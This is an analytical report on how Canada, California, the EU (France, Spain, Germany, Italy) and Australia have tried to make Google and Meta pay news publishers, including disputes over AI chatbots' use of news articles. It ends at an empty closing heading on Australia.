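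Over the longer run, influencers have taken up more of the space. Lavigne and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 160,000 transcripts of 2025 YouTube and TikTok videos on politics and current affairs. Reporting made up 80% of what news organisations posted, while influencers mixed reporting with opinion and analysis. Influencers presented claims without attribution 76% of the time, compared with 31% for news organisations, and their videos were more emotional.

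Meta's block does not explain all of this. Parker and colleagues were surprised to find that influencers' engagement on Facebook did not change when the block began, and short videos have become popular in many countries where Facebook still carries news. Canadian news organisations' posts on X also fell by 55% between January 2023 and December 2025, although X did not block them. The outlets still do well on some platforms where they can compete. During 135 major news events, they drew 88% of the engagement on TikTok and 68% on YouTube, but influencers drew 89% on X.

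### What Meta lost

Meta says it lost little by withdrawing news. It told Reuters in 2024 that people kept coming to Facebook and Instagram, and it has long said the Act rests on a "fundamentally flawed premise".

Independent evidence largely supports the view that news matters little to Facebook. Parker and colleagues chose 589 groups whose members had often shared news links, because activity there should have dropped after Meta withdrew news if news mattered to the platform. Across more than 1.5 million posts, they found no change in the number of posts or the average number of reactions. The number of people posting also did not change in the 60 groups they examined more closely. The study had no comparison group outside Canada and did not measure advertising revenue or time spent on the site, but its findings are consistent with the result of Google's European experiment.

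Meta apparently expected continuing to carry news to cost it more than the news was worth, and news outlets bore most of the harm from its withdrawal.

### Has Meta really left?

News still circulates on Meta's services, so the Act may still apply to the company. In the 2024 survey, 36% of Canadian users said they had seen content from news organisations, or links to it, on Facebook or Instagram in the previous six months. Some users get around the block by altering a web address slightly and telling others how to repair it, or by linking to a publisher's post on X. A screenshot reproduces part of an article, and the Act covers reproducing news as well as linking to it. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's researchers said that Meta should arguably still be subject to the Act. The government also said in 2024 that Meta might be, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's news ban in Canada has led to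 a media disaster*.

MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), from a blog that is openly hostile to Meta, states that the company lets minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day. By its count, a legal challenge over this had been waiting at the CRTC for 290 days as of 21 November 2026, so it dates from early February.

A ruling against Meta would not necessarily lead to payments to publishers. Meta could respond by closing the gaps in its news block, starting with the outlets it has missed. Screenshots would be harder to block, though researchers found them with an image classifier and Meta has far greater resources. Tighter blocking would remove the news that Canadians still see on its platforms. But the complaint may give Meta a reason to want an exemption, because the company can't be certain that it owes nothing while the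 case is open.

### The talks of 2026

Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, has publicly promoted a settlement since early 2026. On 4 November she told Politico that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year, and that trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" resolve the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interprets these statements as a pressure tactic. He doesn't believe Meta will allow links it has to pay for, so he expects the government to weaken the Act heavily or repeal it, as it did with its digital services tax in 2025.

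The evidence for the terms of the offer is weaker. Later in November, Politico cited one unnamed official in reporting that Meta and the government had been close to a deal in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), which summarises that report, Meta proposed to stop blocking news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, the body that distributes Google's money. In return, it would receive an exemption from the Act. The proposal was reportedly part of the wider trade negotiations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The public got there first. Carney got there later* (2026) dates the collapse of those negotiations to 21 August. Canada accused the White House of making last-minute demands that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

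Marc Miller, the culture minister, declined to discuss any of this on 18 November and called the discussions with Meta confidential. His answer suggests that discussions took place but doesn't confirm the terms. Earlier that month he had said that the Online News Act and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Paul Deegan, who runs News Media Canada, is sceptical about the reports. In August, after a meeting with Miller's office, he said he saw "zero evidence" that the government was moving away from the Act (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift*). In November he told MediaPolicy.ca that the half-dozen people on the Canadian side who knew about the trade talks were not leaking.

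If the reports are accurate, the commercial deals would be what MediaPolicy.ca describes as licences for Meta to feed Canadian articles into its AI products. Meta already has such licences with publishers elsewhere, including Reuters, News Corp and Le Monde, but none in Canada. The blog says Meta put the Canadian deals on hold and would resume them once it had an exemption. It would pay nothing for links. The blog objects that Meta would again choose which outlets to pay and mostly dictate the price, as it did before the Act, and that it was going to seek AI licences in Canada anyway. Outlets that care more about reaching readers than about compensation would get Facebook and Instagram back, though many have since built audiences on YouTube and TikTok.

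Publishers' traffic from Meta and their AI income would therefore depend on the same negotiation. This gives Meta more leverage than it had in 2023, when it could only offer to keep news on its platforms. It can now offer to restore traffic that publishers have gone without for three years, and it can do so without paying for links.

In a recent report, the House of Commons heritage committee recommended that the government uphold the Online News Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it to address AI's effect on Canadian news media. The government is not required to follow these recommendations.

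Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian media workers, wrote to Miller on 2 December. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor's president, Lana Payne, asks him to reject any deal that lacks meaningful support and fair compensation, and notes that 142 local outlets have closed in the past five years. She writes that any agreement worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. Two salaries at the Collective would fall far short, and the value of any AI licences is unknown. However, Google and Meta differ in what they stand to lose by refusing a deal, and Meta has already gone three years without news in Canada. The scope of an exemption may matter as much as the sum, because a broadly worded one could leave Meta's AI products outside the Act if Parliament later extended it to AI answers.

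## Google's payments in exchange for exemption in Canada and California

On 29 June 2023, a week after the Online News Act became law, Google announced that it would remove links to Canadian news from its search engine once the Act took effect. Unlike Meta, it never carried out its threat. In November it agreed to pay Canadian news businesses C$100 million a year, and in October 2024 the CRTC exempted it for five years from the duty to bargain.

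### Why Google paid and Meta left

The available measurements don't explain the difference, because Google's European experiment and Parker and colleagues' study of Canadian Facebook groups suggest that news is worth little to Google or Meta in the short run.

Missing news is more noticeable in search than in a feed, though. People use a search engine to look for something specific, and without news Google would have had little to show someone looking up a wildfire near their town or last night's provincial election. Facebook chooses what goes into a feed, so another post replaces a missing article, which helps explain why so few Canadian users noticed the block. A search engine that often can't answer questions about current events might lose users to a rival over time. Google's test was too short to detect that, so there is little data to support this argument.

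Meta and Google also faced different terms. Meta had already stopped carrying news in Canada when the government published its first draft of the exemption rules in September 2023. Google was still negotiating, and the final rules included a fixed price written for Google alone.

### From a formula to a fixed sum

Under Canada's draft *Regulations Respecting the Application of the Online News Act* (Canada Gazette, 2023), a platform could earn an exemption through agreements worth more than a set amount. That amount was 4% of the platform's global revenue multiplied by Canada's share of the world economy (about 2%). Officials estimated that this would require C$172 million a year from Google and C$62 million from Meta, according to the Ottawa Business Journal.

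Google objected that the formula set a minimum payment but no maximum, which exposed it to unlimited liability. Several news businesses shared the concern because they feared what would happen to them if Google left. The government dropped the formula. In the final version, Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024), the largest search engine meets the financial test by paying C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Officials wrote that they wanted "to ensure Google's continued participation". They also granted Google's request for a statement that agreements need not include payment for merely giving access to news, so the company can say that it doesn't pay for links.

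The final sum was 42% below the estimate for Google and 57% below the C$234 million expected from both companies. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, still said the deal showed that Google would pay "fair market value", according to Falls Church News-Press' *Google Agrees to Pay Canadian Media for News* (2023). But neither the formula nor the fixed sum came from a market, and the government settled on a sum that Google would pay without leaving. The officials' estimate implies that they put Google's relevant Canadian revenue at about C$4.3 billion, so C$100 million is roughly 2.3% of it. That is far below the share Holder and colleagues proposed for American publishers, but more than Google's own experiment would justify.

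There is no fixed price for exempting Meta. For any platform other than the largest search engine, the CRTC must judge whether the total contribution is sufficient, taking into account the platform's share of Canadian online advertising. The terms of an exemption for Meta would therefore be much more open to argument than Google's were.

### How the collective divides the money

The regulations let a platform meet most of the other conditions through one agreement with a group open to every eligible outlet. Google invited organisations to apply to be that group and chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit that publishers and broadcasters founded in May 2024. News businesses receive money in proportion to the number of full-time journalists they employ to produce original online news, regardless of how much traffic they get from Google.

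Some large media companies, including Bell and the CBC, asked the CRTC to count only employees. Many smaller outlets wanted freelancers included, and the collective proposed counting them at a lower weight. The CRTC (2024) decided to count only employees. This excluded newsrooms such as The Rover, a Montreal site that relied on freelancers. Its two owners have since incorporated and put themselves on the payroll at minimum wage, hoping to qualify, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025).

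The collective may keep up to 2% of the first C$100 million for administration, which leaves C$98 million. The CBC may receive at most 7% of that (C$6.86 million) and other broadcasters at most 30% (C$29.4 million), leaving about C$61.7 million for newspapers, magazines and news sites. In December 2024 the collective estimated that publishers would get C$13,798 per full-time journalist and broadcasters C$6,806, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Google sends funds to journalism collective* (2025). Those rates imply about 4,500 journalists at publishers and 4,300 at broadcasters. Broadcasters get about half as much per journalist because of the 30% cap. The government justified the cap by saying that the written press depends more on platforms.

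Hill Times Publishing, an Ottawa company, got C$188,219 as its first instalment, according to the CRTC's *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* (2025). The collective meant this to be 60% of the company's share for the year, so the full share would be about C$314,000, the amount for nearly 23 journalists. *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026), which one of the company's own publications carried, gives the company's final total for the year as C$333,805. The extra 6% probably came from other applicants, whose claims shrank when the collective checked them. In 2026 the company received C$409,474, 23% more, although the whole fund grew by only 2.5%. It may have hired more journalists, or the money may have been split among fewer claims.

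The first payments went out in March 2025, 21 months after the Act became law. The collective had confirmed that recipients were eligible but had not yet checked their staff numbers in detail. Some recipients had counted freelancers or overstated their hours. The collective has since recovered or deducted most of the overpayments. A board member told Legree that less than 0.1% of the first year's money was unrecoverable.

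By the end of June 2026, the collective had paid 445 businesses a total of C$96.7 million for the first year. *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done* (Quintet, 2026) reports that publishers received C$60.7 million, broadcasters C$29.2 million and the CBC its C$6.86 million. In the CRTC's list of payments up to July 2025, more than three-quarters of recipients had received under C$100,000, and one small radio station had received C$153.92.

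The newspaper chain Postmedia has received about C$16.9 million over two years and Bell Media C$16.8 million, according to *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (Mastracci, 2026), a critical article in an outlet that refuses the funding. The five largest recipients have received about a third of the money. The Tyee, a Vancouver site with about 25 staff, received about C$491,000 over the same period, or just under C$10,000 a year per employee.

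### California's agreement

In August 2024, California's legislators dropped two bills in return for a five-year funding agreement with Google. One would have made large platforms pay a "journalism usage fee" when they sold advertising alongside news, and the other would also have made Google pay. Google had spent a record US$11 million on lobbying against the bills, according to Redheaded Blackbelt's *Newsom plans no new journalism funding* (2026). Under the agreement, the state would put US$70 million into a fund for local news and Google would add US$55 million in new money. Google would also continue the US$10 million a year that it already gave to newsrooms, which brought the advertised total to US$175 million.

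The agreement also included an "AI innovation accelerator", according to *California and Google Finalize Civic Media Fund*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. The summary says the state planned to contribute US$30 million in the first year and Google US$15 million. In May 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, facing a state budget shortfall, cut the state's share to US$10 million, and Google said it would match only that amount.

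The legislature approved the reduced sum in September 2025. The law gave the governor's business office control over grants from public money, with an advisory board to recommend how to spend private contributions (LegiScan, *CA SB155*). The programme announced its first awards on 23 November 2026, 27 months after the agreement. They range from US$20,000 to US$250,000 (Newsroom America, *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms*, 2026), and more than 60% of the recipients have fewer than ten staff. The awards total more than the state's contribution, so some of Google's money must have reached newsrooms, but none of this round went to the AI accelerator. The business office expects another round in summer 2027 (GO-Biz, *California Civic Media Program*).

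Google has matched US$10 million in California, 18% of what it promised to the fund, more than two years into the five-year agreement. In Canada, which has a similar population, it pays about US$72 million every year. Much of the difference is probably due to what happens if Google stops paying. In Canada, it would lose its exemption, and every eligible outlet could demand bargaining and then arbitration. California's legislators had already given up their bills, so they would have to start again. The state was also in a poor position to complain because it had cut its own contribution first.

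Newsom has since signed a law that gives newsrooms tax credits for employing local journalists, at a cost of about US$40 million a year, according to *Unpacking the New California Subsidy for News* (Tofel, 2026). The credits will cost taxpayers more each year than the fund has awarded so far. A newsroom must have at least one local reporter to qualify, so a site run entirely by AI can't claim the credits.

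### What a fixed payment gives up

The main attraction of the Canadian arrangement was certainty. Google knows what it will pay until October 2029, apart from inflation and the regulator's fees, which the CRTC (2026) set at C$2.3 million for the current year. Outlets know the size of the fund, though each one's share depends on how many journalists the others employ. Both sides also avoid paying for hundreds of arbitrations.

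The fixed sum makes payments predictable but caps them. It rises only with consumer prices, whereas payments under the draft formula would have risen with Google's revenue. Canadian online advertising grew by 47% between 2021 and 2024, from C$12.3 billion to C$18.1 billion.

The payment is also a lump sum that doesn't depend on how much news Google uses. This benefits readers, because a charge per link would give Google a reason to show fewer links. But publishers get no more if Google finds a more profitable use for their work. A fixed total can also make job losses harder to see. If publishers cut a fifth of their journalists, Google would still pay the same total, and the payment for each remaining journalist would rise from about C$13,800 to C$17,200.

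The five-year term isn't fully secure either, because Google's agreement with the collective allows for early termination and the CRTC can review the exemption at any time. If the arrangement ended, publishers would have to rely on the Act itself, which the US Trade Representative has listed as a trade irritant, according to Canadian Heritage's *Implementing the Online News Act* (2026).

### If AI answers replace links before 2029

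MediaPolicy.ca argues that Google is already replacing its list of links with AI answers, at some cost to its own advertising revenue. The C$100 million would continue if AI answers replaced the links, but it may not make up for the visits publishers would lose. Google's estimate of what its traffic was worth to Australian publishers in 2018 comes to roughly C$200 million. If its traffic is worth at least as much to Canadian publishers, which serve a larger population, losing half of it would cancel out the payment. The estimate may be too high, because Google produced it to show how much free links benefited publishers. A publisher that depends heavily on search and employs few journalists would be worse off after a much smaller loss of traffic.

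Canadian publishers probably couldn't use the Act to ask for more. The exemption covers Google Search as a whole, including AI Overviews, so Google would have a strong argument that it has no duty to bargain over them until 2029. Google's Gemini chatbot is a separate product, but the regulations apply only to search engines and social media services with at least 20 million monthly users in Canada. The duty to bargain would cover Gemini only if a regulator treated it as a search engine.

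Publishers can also turn to copyright law, but the agreement bars members of the collective from suing Google for infringement when it makes their news available in the way the Act permits. Several publishers feared that Google could use this clause to protect AI training. Google told the CRTC that the clause covers only making news available on the service named in the agreement, and the CRTC took a similar view and left it unchanged. Members therefore appear to keep the right to sue over training. It is much less clear whether they can sue over AI answers in Search, because Google could argue that an answer citing an article makes the article available, while a publisher could argue that the answer is a substitute the Act was never meant to cover.

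The government must review the Act by 2028, which gives it a chance to settle this before the exemption expires. Its position in the next negotiation will depend partly on whether Google could still threaten to remove news. That is fairly simple to do on a page of links. To remove news from AI answers, Google would have to refuse questions about Canadian events or answer them from government pages, foreign media and social media posts, and users might notice the difference.

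## Europe's press publishers' right and the French rulings against Google

Australia and Canada made platforms negotiate with publishers, whereas European governments began with copyright, giving publishers a right over the online reuse of their articles and leaving them to sell permission. Germany and Spain tried this before the European Union did. Google ended up using the articles for free in Germany and closed its news service in Spain.

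### Germany's waiver and Spain's compulsory fee

A German law that took effect in August 2013 gave press publishers control over commercial reuse of their articles by search engines and aggregators, except for single words and very short extracts. Axel Springer, which owns Bild and Die Welt, joined other publishers in a collecting society called VG Media to demand payment. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only the headlines of VG Media's members, without extracts or preview images. Most members then gave Google a free licence. Axel Springer refused to do so for four of its sites, but granted the licence after about two weeks. It reported that visits to the four sites from Google's search engine had fallen by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%.

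Germany's competition authority declined to pursue Google over this in 2015 because it thought a search engine could reasonably leave out extracts that might infringe a new and unclear right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2019 that the law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

A 2014 Spanish law required aggregators that showed extracts to pay publishers a fee, which publishers could not waive. Google News closed in Spain that December, though Google's ordinary search engine kept showing Spanish news. Google News returned in June 2022, after Spain had replaced the compulsory fee with rules that let publishers negotiate for themselves.

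Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records to compare Spaniards who had used Google News before it closed in Spain with similar people who had not. The former users read about 20% less news after the closure, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by 10%. Small publishers bore nearly all of that loss, while traffic to large ones did not change significantly. The former users replaced some of the lost reading, but they read less breaking and hard news.

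Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, compared the change in visits to Spanish news outlets with the change at outlets that the closure of Google News in Spain did not affect. They found that daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8–14%, and by more at outlets with few visits and few foreign readers. They also found that Axel Springer's outlets lost 8% of their visits in the German dispute.

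The 10% estimate for Spain applies only to people who had used Google News, while the 8–14% estimate covers all readers. The first estimate should therefore have been smaller if measured across all readers, so the size of the effect is less certain than the similar figures suggest. Both studies found that small outlets suffered most. Spain's association of daily newspaper publishers, which represented the largest titles, had campaigned for the fee.

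### Article 15

The EU extended the German idea to all its members in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, which created the press publishers' right. The right lasts for two years after publication and does not apply to private use by individuals. Like the German law, it excludes "individual words or very short extracts" and links, and the directive does not define "very short".

Under the exceptions, a search engine can still list a bare link to an article if the publisher refuses permission, as Google had shown in Germany. The search engine loses little, but the publisher becomes harder to notice among rivals whose listings still carry text and photographs.

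France was the first country to put the right into national law, in July 2019. Platforms must negotiate payment for any reuse outside the exceptions, according to a 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. Publishers and news agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) both hold the right, and platforms must give them the information they need to work out a fair price.

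### Google asks for free licences

Shortly before the French law took effect on 24 October 2019, Google announced that it would stop showing extracts, photographs and videos unless publishers let it use them for free. The vast majority agreed. According to *Related rights*, a notice from the French competition authority, the new licences allowed Google to show more of their content than before.

AFP and two publishers' associations complained to the Autorité in November 2019. The Autorité took a very different view from its German counterpart. Google handled about 90% of searches in France. At 32 titles whose data Google did not dispute, search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the visits that came through other services. The Autorité concluded that publishers had no choice but to accept Google's terms. It also found that they would lose traffic and income whether Google downgraded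 one publisher or all of them, which counts against the idea that publishers could solve the problem by refusing the terms together.

Google argued that the law allowed free licences. The Autorité accepted that a publisher could grant one, but thought that a dominant company imposing a price of zero on every publisher was probably abusing its position. In April 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or news agency that asked, and to make an offer within three months that covered the period since the law took effect. Google also could not change how it indexed, ranked or displayed their articles during the talks. A French publisher could now hold out for a better price without the loss of traffic that Axel Springer had suffered.

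### The first fine and the commitments

Google steered its talks with publishers towards Showcase, the licensing programme it had also pushed in Australia, according to *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, the Autorité de la concurrence's notice of the €500 million fine it imposed on Google in July 2021. Showcase required publishers to select articles and supply long extracts or full texts. Payment for what Google already displayed became a minor part of the package and was not priced separately. In some cases Google also tied Showcase to its subscription service, from which it takes a percentage of what readers pay.

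In calculating its offers, Google counted only the advertising revenue from search pages that displayed press content. It refused to pay titles without official status as political and general news, although it estimated that it earned more direct revenue from those titles than from the ones it was willing to pay. It also withheld the data behind its offers. The magazine L'Express complained to the Autorité that Google's offer included no formula or supporting figures.

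The main association of daily newspapers, the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (Apig), had by then signed an agreement with Google. The Autorité did not accept this as proof of good faith, because the publishers had signed from a weak position. It ordered Google to make proper offers within two months or pay up to €900,000 per day of delay.

In June 2022 Google withdrew its appeal against the fine and accepted binding commitments, set out in the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments*. They last five years, and the Autorité can renew them once. Google must send a publisher basic data within ten working days of a request, including how often its articles appear, how often people click on them, and Google's relevant French revenue. An independent trustee sees the most sensitive figures and can settle disputes about data with opinions that bind Google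 but not publishers. Google must make an offer within three months. If the offer does not lead to a deal, arbitrators can set the payment, and Google pays their fees if the publisher asks. Google must negotiate over Showcase separately.

These terms resemble a bargaining code, but they bind only one company. The arbitrators may name any figure, whereas an Australian panel must choose one side's offer. The French arrangement gives publishers better access to information, which Australian publishers could request only once, after arbitration had begun.

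### Bard and the second fine

On 20 March 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence announced a further fine of €250 million against Google for breaking four of its seven commitments and failing to cooperate fully with the trustee (*Related rights*, 2024). Google did not contest the facts and received a reduced penalty through a settlement.

Much of the decision concerns how Google calculated payments. Google set a threshold below which a publisher received nothing, and it ignored differences in how attractive publishers' content was. It also assigned only a marginal share to indirect revenue, which is what Google gains when news brings people to its services, keeps them there and yields data for targeting ads. Earlier French decisions had found indirect revenue to be the largest part of the value.

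The decision also covered Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in France in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. The Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had used publishers' articles to train Bard's underlying model and ground its answers, and had displayed the articles, all without informing the publishers or the regulator. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of Bard had to block Google's crawler entirely, which would also have removed it from Google Search and Google News. Google then introduced a separate opt-out, Google-Extended.

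This broke Google's commitments, which barred it from letting talks about payment for news affect its other dealings with publishers. By tying the chatbot to search, Google had made refusing the chatbot very damaging for publishers. The Autorité did not decide whether the press publishers' right covers AI, but it could still fine Google because the commitments required Google to be open about how it used publishers' content. Google-Extended did not cover AI features inside the search engine, and Britain's competition regulator has since made its own rule on opting out of those.

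### Google's test of search without news

The argument about indirect revenue is the background to Google's 2024–25 experiment, which removed European news for 1% of users in eight EU countries and found no detectable effect on revenue. Google had planned to include France, but the magazine publishers' association went to court in Paris, arguing that the test would break Google's commitments. In November 2024 a judge ordered Google not to run it there. The results therefore exclude France, whose competition authority had studied the question more closely than any other in the EU.

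The experiment counted revenue across all of Google's services, so it should have shown some of the loss if news earned Google large indirect sums. The result is evidence against the Autorité's view, at least over a few months.

But the test does not settle what Google owes under French law, which bases payment on what a platform earns from showing press content rather than on what it would lose without it. If a user reads a headline, stays to search for a hotel and clicks an advertisement, French law may count part of that revenue as due to the news. Google's test would count none of it if the user would have searched for the hotel anyway. Google's measure still matters in a negotiation, even where the law uses another, because it shows how much Google can afford to pay before it would rather leave.

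### What the EU Court allows

Italy went further than France by letting its communications regulator, AGCOM, determine the payment if talks between platforms and publishers fail. Its law also requires platforms to negotiate, hand over data and keep publishers' content as visible as before during the talks. Meta challenged these rules, and the CJEU ruled on them on 12 May 2026.

The Court mostly sided with Italy. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) explains that only the platforms have the information needed to value their use of news, so publishers bargain from a weaker position. The duties limit a platform's freedom to run its business, but the Court thought them justified if the Italian court confirms that they are proportionate. In *Meta v. AGCOM*, IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal newsletter, calls the ruling an "important endorsement" of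 the Italian model.

The ruling also sets two limits. Payment must be in return for permission, so a publisher must remain free to refuse permission or to grant it for free. The blog post *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* stresses that a state cannot turn the right into a mere claim to money. Spain's old fee, which publishers could not waive, would fail this test. The second limit, which matters more to platforms, is that a platform owes nothing if it does not use press articles. Italy may stop a platform from hiding news to pressure publishers during negotiations, but the ruling does not require any platform to carry news indefinitely. Meta could therefore still block news in Europe, as it did in Canada.

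France has since moved closer to the Italian model. In July 2026 the Autorité ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with publishers and agencies and to supply data (Clubic's *Droits voisins*, 2026). Parliament then passed a law on 19 November that requires Google and Meta to pay publishers for the content they use (AFP's *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient*, 2026). The media regulator, Arcom, can now demand data, impose penalties and set the payment itself (Boero's *Droits voisins*, 2026). The law appeared in the official gazette on 27 November (Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins*, 2026).

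### When an AI answer needs permission

The CJEU has not yet ruled on AI answers, but a case is pending. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google in Budapest. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. One disputed answer summarised a story about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the CJEU in April 2025, and the judges heard the case in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert).

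On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a ruling to the judges, who are free to disagree. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them in any case. He adds, provisionally, that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, unless rights holders have opted out.

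The Advocate General thinks that grounding is an online use, so the press publishers' right can apply to it. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's summary of the opinion, describes two tests: whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat facts. The company running the chatbot is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

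Whether a chatbot's answer infringes the press publishers' right depends largely on whether it copies an article's expression or only reports its facts. Suppose a local paper reveals that the mayor sold public land to his brother-in-law. A chatbot that follows the article's wording and structure for four paragraphs may infringe the paper's right. One that reports the sale, the price and the family connection in its own words probably does not, though its users have just as little reason to visit the paper's site. Language models are good at rewriting, so a developer could avoid most claims by having its model paraphrase more thoroughly. Publishers would then get little from the right for the stories that cost them most to report, because those stories are valuable mainly for their facts.

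Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion on other grounds. He counts 34 premises about how the market works, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, and he points out that no competition authority has found this. The French decisions support him, since they describe publishers who accepted a price of zero because they depended on Google's traffic. A right to refuse does little for such a publisher unless a regulator also protects it from the consequences of refusing.

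Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, find Like Company's complaint plausible but urge caution because they consider the Hungarian court's questions problematic. They would prefer the Court to decide as little as possible.

### AI Overviews reach France

Google launched AI Overviews in France in July 2026 without consulting publishers, according to Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026). Within weeks Apig asked the Autorité to make Google "respect the commitments made in 2022" (Euronews, 2026, in *Résumés IA*). The publishers want an order like the one against Meta, which would require Google to return to negotiations with a plan for payment (Stanciuc, 2026, in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Google responded that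 it had updated its method of paying the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). Nearly 300 titles were behind the complaint, according to that article's headline. In October a coalition of French media publishers also complained to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search (Burnod, 2026, in *Google AI Overview*).

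The complaint to the Autorité raises the question of how far a settlement about links and extracts applies to AI overviews. The commitments cover payment for reproducing protected content on Google's services. If the CJEU adopts Szpunar's distinction, Google could argue that it owes nothing for an overview that only restates facts, because the overview reproduces no protected content. Publishers could reply that the Autorité has already penalised Google for using their articles in an AI product without telling them, before anyone had decided whether the right applied. That argument may get them information and a separate opt-out, but it is a weaker basis for payment. The commitments expire in mid-2027 unless the Autorité renews them.

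## Australia's levy of 2026 on platforms that make no news deals

Under European law, a platform owes nothing if it does not use press articles, and Meta could likewise avoid Australia's 2021 code by not carrying news. Australia has since removed that option with a tax, the News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect on 27 August 2026. It charges the largest search and social media companies 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news. They can reduce or cancel the charge by making deals with Australian publishers.

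### Who has to pay

A corporate group owes the levy if it meets two tests, according to *Australia* (2026), a summary of the law by the accounting firm KPMG. It must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search service with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian advertising on those services. The government expects the levy to apply to Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn.

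LinkedIn is the least certain of the four. Ministers removed an exemption for professional networking sites because the sites had grown and their users now share a lot of news. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, points out in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the Act defines social media by interaction for "social purposes", which do not include business purposes.

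The government changed the main terms several times in the four months before the vote:

| | April draft | 3 August | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue taxed | All Australian revenue | Digital advertising | Digital advertising |
| News groups a platform must pay | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Most of the charge one group can cancel | 25% | about 17% | 25% |

Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said that a levy on all revenue would have discouraged technology companies from expanding their other activities in Australia, according to an Australian Government transcript. He expected the higher rate to make up for the narrower base. Nine and News Corp objected to the lower cap. *Labor shifts News Bargaining Initiative after media backlash* (Gosby, 2026) reports industry estimates that the largest groups could have lost up to 40% of the value of their existing deals. The government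 restored the cap the following week.

The government raised the rate to 2.75% in a last-minute amendment after pressure from the opposition. Mulino had estimated that deals would bring publishers A$200–250 million a year. The opposition senator Sarah Henderson said in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate* that this was unacceptable because deals under the 2021 code had already been worth at least A$250 million a year. Many news reports of the vote still gave the rate as 2.5%.

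### Eight deals or A$110 million

A platform that earned A$4 billion from Australian advertising in the base year, two years before the year of the charge, would owe a levy of A$110 million. Each dollar it pays a large news group cuts the levy by A$1.50, so A$73.3 million in such deals would reduce the levy to zero. Each dollar it pays a small or medium group, broadly one with turnover below A$50 million, cuts the levy by A$2, so A$55 million in deals with these groups alone would eliminate it.

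The platform cannot cancel the whole levy by paying a single publisher, because deals with any one news group can offset no more than 25% of the charge. In this example the cap is A$27.5 million, which the platform reaches by paying a large group A$18.3 million or a small one A$13.75 million. Deals at the cap with four large groups would therefore cancel the levy.

But the platform gets no reduction unless it spends money with at least eight groups. With seven deals, it would pay for all seven and still owe A$110 million. The last four deals may be cheap, because KPMG and the law firm JWS list no minimum deal size among the conditions. A platform might sign four contracts at A$18.3 million each and add four very small ones.

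Tax rules widen the cost gap between making deals and paying the levy. Platforms can deduct the cost of deals, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026), but not the levy, according to the Australian Taxation Office's notice *News bargaining incentive*. If the platform has enough taxable profit in Australia to use the deduction, A$73.3 million in deals would cost it about A$51 million after tax at the country's 30% company rate, less than half the cost of the levy.

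The better offset rate for small publishers may not change much. If the average contract were worth A$500,000, a platform would need 110 contracts to offset its whole levy. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the lifestyle site Man of Many, argued that no offset rate would make hundreds of separate agreements worth negotiating. His comments appear in *Final News Bargaining Incentive draft leaves room for improvement* (2026), from the Public Interest Journalism Initiative, an Australian advocacy group. Collective deals would reduce the number of negotiations, and small publishers have bargained collectively before.

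### What withdrawing news now achieves

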